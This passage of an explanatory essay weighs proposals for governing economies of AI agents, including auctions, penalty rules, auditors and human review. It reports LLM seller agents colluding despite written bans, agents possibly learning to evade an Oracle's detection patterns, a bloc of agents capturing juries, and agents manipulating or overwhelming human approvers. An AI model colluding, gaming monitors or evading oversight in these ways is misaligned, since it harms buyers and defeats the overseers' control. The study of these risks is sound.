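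Nobody has to approve the forecasts. But if the wholesaler's agent tries to act on them outside the market, by paying a port to change a ship's berth, a person might have to confirm the payment. Overseers also analyze every emergency pause before the system fully reopens.

If the forecasts are fraudulent, investigators can trace them through the ledger to the forecaster's owner. An insurer might compensate the injured party and could then charge the owner more. If several agents caused the harm together, the law might treat them like a firm, which is liable for what its employees do. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) present List's idea of group agency as one answer to how the law should treat swarms. But a temporary team of agents with four owners may lack the assets and address that a firm has.

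### Equal budgets and shared missions

*Virtual Agent Economies* also discusses how a market could treat people fairly when some are richer than others. It uses an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount of a special currency. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

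Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 credits, and their agents bid for a fast computing slot and a dataset in second-price auctions.

| | Value of slot | Value of dataset | Wins | Pays | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | Slot | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 45 | Dataset | 20 | 80 |

Ana values her slot and remaining credits at 130 and Ben's dataset and credits at 100. Ben values his own share at 125 and Ana's at 100. Neither prefers the other's share, so the auction passes the no-envy test.

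Equal budgets are not enough if one agent is better at bidding. Suppose Ben's agent misjudges the dataset and offers only 15. Ana now wins both items for 65 and keeps 35 credits. Ben keeps his 100 credits but would value Ana's share at 130, so the auction fails the test.

People with weaker AI agents may get worse deals without noticing. Baronchelli reports on Anthropic's Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or weaker model. The stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals as almost equally fair.

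Equal budgets also give people a reason to claim more than one. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. People without agents would still need another way to have a say.

The same paper proposes "mission economies", which pay agents for contributing to a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on directing markets towards social problems. When one agent relies on others, the market would trace the value back through them and pay each agent for its part. Agents may be easier to steer this way than people, whose motives are more complicated.

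The DeepMind team acknowledges that missions have often disappointed. Critics say that governments define them too simply, impose them from above, listen to too few groups and favour particular industries. Success at one mission can also harm another, as when an environmental goal slows growth in poorer countries.

For example, a payment for every tonne of plastic that agents arrange to remove from rivers could reward somebody for dumping plastic upstream. The operator of an agent market could change the payment quickly, but only after noticing the problem. The team also assumes that people have already agreed on the mission through some democratic process, and reaching that agreement is often the hardest part.

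### Explicit rules with penalties

*Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) responds to DeepMind's proposal with a narrower plan that relies on public rules, penalties and separate enforcement roles. It distinguishes a norm, such as "sellers must not divide the market", from a rule, which adds a penalty for breaking it. On this view, a prompt that forbids collusion is only a norm, and agents may ignore it when collusion is profitable.

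The plan centres on a governance graph, which lists the statuses an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended, and good behaviour lets it return to active. A published file, the manifest, sets out the rules. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public data and another called the Controller applies the penalties, and neither requires access to an agent's internal reasoning.

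Penalties deter collusion when

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $300 and the chance of a penalty is 60%, the penalty has to cost at least $500.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested such rules on pairs of sellers that could divide two goods between them. Each seller chose how much of each good to produce. The researchers ran three models and three mixed pairs 15 times each under every set of rules. The Oracle looked for signs such as one seller dominating a good. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%.

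| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with moderate collusion or worse | 88.9% | 88.9% | 52.2% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models but didn't eliminate it. More than half of the 90 runs with enforcement still had at least moderate collusion, and 81 involved at least one warning or penalty. The written ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more.

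The Oracle also penalised much the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so sellers may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Their lower profits don't prove that competition increased, because fines also reduce profits. The prices buyers paid would be a better test.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach becomes more useful as groups grow. Checking how every pair of agents behaves together means examining 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. The graph stays the same size, so its designers need to check it only once and can then track each agent's standing.

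This underestimates the work involved. The proof shows that a large enough penalty stops any one agent from gaining by breaking the rules on its own. It does not cover agents that break them together, which is how bidders cheat an auction and how a dishonest bloc took over DeepMind's juries. The profit from joint cheating may grow with the number of agents, so a penalty that deters two sellers might not deter 200.

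The two proposals also differ on secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues would hide what triggers an intervention, as financial auditors do, because agents that know a limit will stay just below it. Pierucci and colleagues would publish everything, so that agents know the penalties for misconduct and outsiders can check the enforcers. A market could compromise by publishing its rules and penalties but not which transactions it will inspect, much as tax authorities do.

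### Who owns the market and writes its rules

Tomašev and colleagues accept that enforcement needs some central system, but warn that a powerful company or a patchwork AGI could capture it and use it against others. An honest operator may also profit from weak rules. If it takes 2% of $10 million in daily sales, each day the market is paused costs it $200,000.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users, is an early conflict over who sets the terms for agents. JOLT Digest, from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves. But it argues that the user should decide on whose behalf an agent acts, and the platform should decide only where the agent may act. Open protocols could then protect the user's authority on every platform.

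Baronchelli addresses the problem of ownership by giving different institutions different powers. One body might write the rules, a second run the market and a third order pauses, so that no owner could weaken the safeguards alone. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want several independent overseers, and licensed private auditors that compete to check compliance. Auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them, so the regulator would have to check the auditors. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) proposes that each company make one named person answerable for the whole system of agents, not just the model inside it.

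### Competition from agents outside

Safety checks cost money and take time, so agents that skip them can charge less. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares this to a fleet of 100 fishing boats that hears a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, but the other ten come home with the catch, so fewer may turn back next time.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. Suppose a certified agent charges $1.10 per job and fails once in 200 jobs, while an uncertified one charges $1.00 and fails once in 50. If each failure costs the buyer $10, the expected cost per job is $1.15 with the certified agent and $1.20 with the uncertified one, so the buyer chooses the certified agent. But if half of the damage falls on other people, the buyer's expected costs are about $1.13 and $1.10, so the buyer chooses the uncertified agent.

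Certification can therefore protect buyers from risks to themselves, but the law has to make buyers pay for harm to others. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that governments could go further and ban transactions with unregistered agents. A ban would work best against agents that need ordinary companies as customers. Some agents already pay for their own computing on blockchain networks that no single party can switch off, and a ban would do little to stop them trading with each other.

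### Several platforms and no common judge

Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose the wholesaler's platform, following its own rules, fines the forecaster because it recorded the forecasts as late. The forecaster belongs to another platform, which recorded them as on time and, also following its own rules, refuses to collect the fine.

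Some harms may not be traceable to any single agent. In experiments Baronchelli worked on, language model agents in a group earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. The groups settled on shared names, and a group could strongly prefer one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own. If agents on several platforms settled on unfair prices in the same way, each platform could inspect its own agents and find nothing wrong.

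Portable identities and signed messages would help establish who sent what, but not whose rules apply. Platforms could choose an outside arbitrator before their agents trade and let it draw on the agents' bonds. Twenty platforms would need 190 agreements if every pair made its own, so a common arbitrator would be more practical.

But a dominant platform may prefer to settle disputes on its own terms, and governments may struggle to make it join. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* describes AI governance as a weak regime with no defined centre or hierarchy. Tomašev and colleagues call for harmonised international standards, which would reduce conflicts between platforms' rules, but someone would still have to decide which ledger was right.

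### Whether human approval can keep pace

Tomašev and colleagues admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions. Suppose a market handles a million transactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then have to review about 10,100 transactions a day, 99% of which are false alarms. At five minutes each, that is a full day's work for 105 people, who may soon approve everything without looking closely. If trade grows tenfold, the market needs more than 1,000 reviewers.

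The proposal uses people only for consequential actions and lets AI overseers handle the rest. Automatic pauses also give people time to investigate while the market is stopped. A pause would have helped in DeepMind's first experiment, where the cheating took 27 minutes. But false alarms would stop the market needlessly, and AI overseers may miss the same things the agents miss. For irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad, the market could cap agents' daily requests at the number people can properly review. That would give up some of the speed that makes agents valuable.

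### What people have tried so far

Researchers have tested some parts of these proposals separately.

| Part | What people have tried |
|---|---|
| Public rules with fines | Simulated markets with two sellers |
| Agents trading for people | Project Deal, with 69 employees of one company |
| Auctions among agents | Economy of Minds, where one team ran every agent, and small trials with special currencies |
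| Enforcement by other agents | DeepMind's simulations with 100 agents |
| Communication standards and digital identities | Working technology, but no complete agent economy built on it |
| Circuit breakers | Financial markets use them, and researchers have begun to design versions for agents |
| Equal budgets, mission economies, charges for duplicate data, detection of intelligence cores | Proposals on paper |

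Nobody appears to have tested all four layers together. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow markets that people can easily control. A useful first trial would include agents with different owners, some uncertified competitors and at least two platforms, because several of the hardest objections apply only when no single organisation is in charge.
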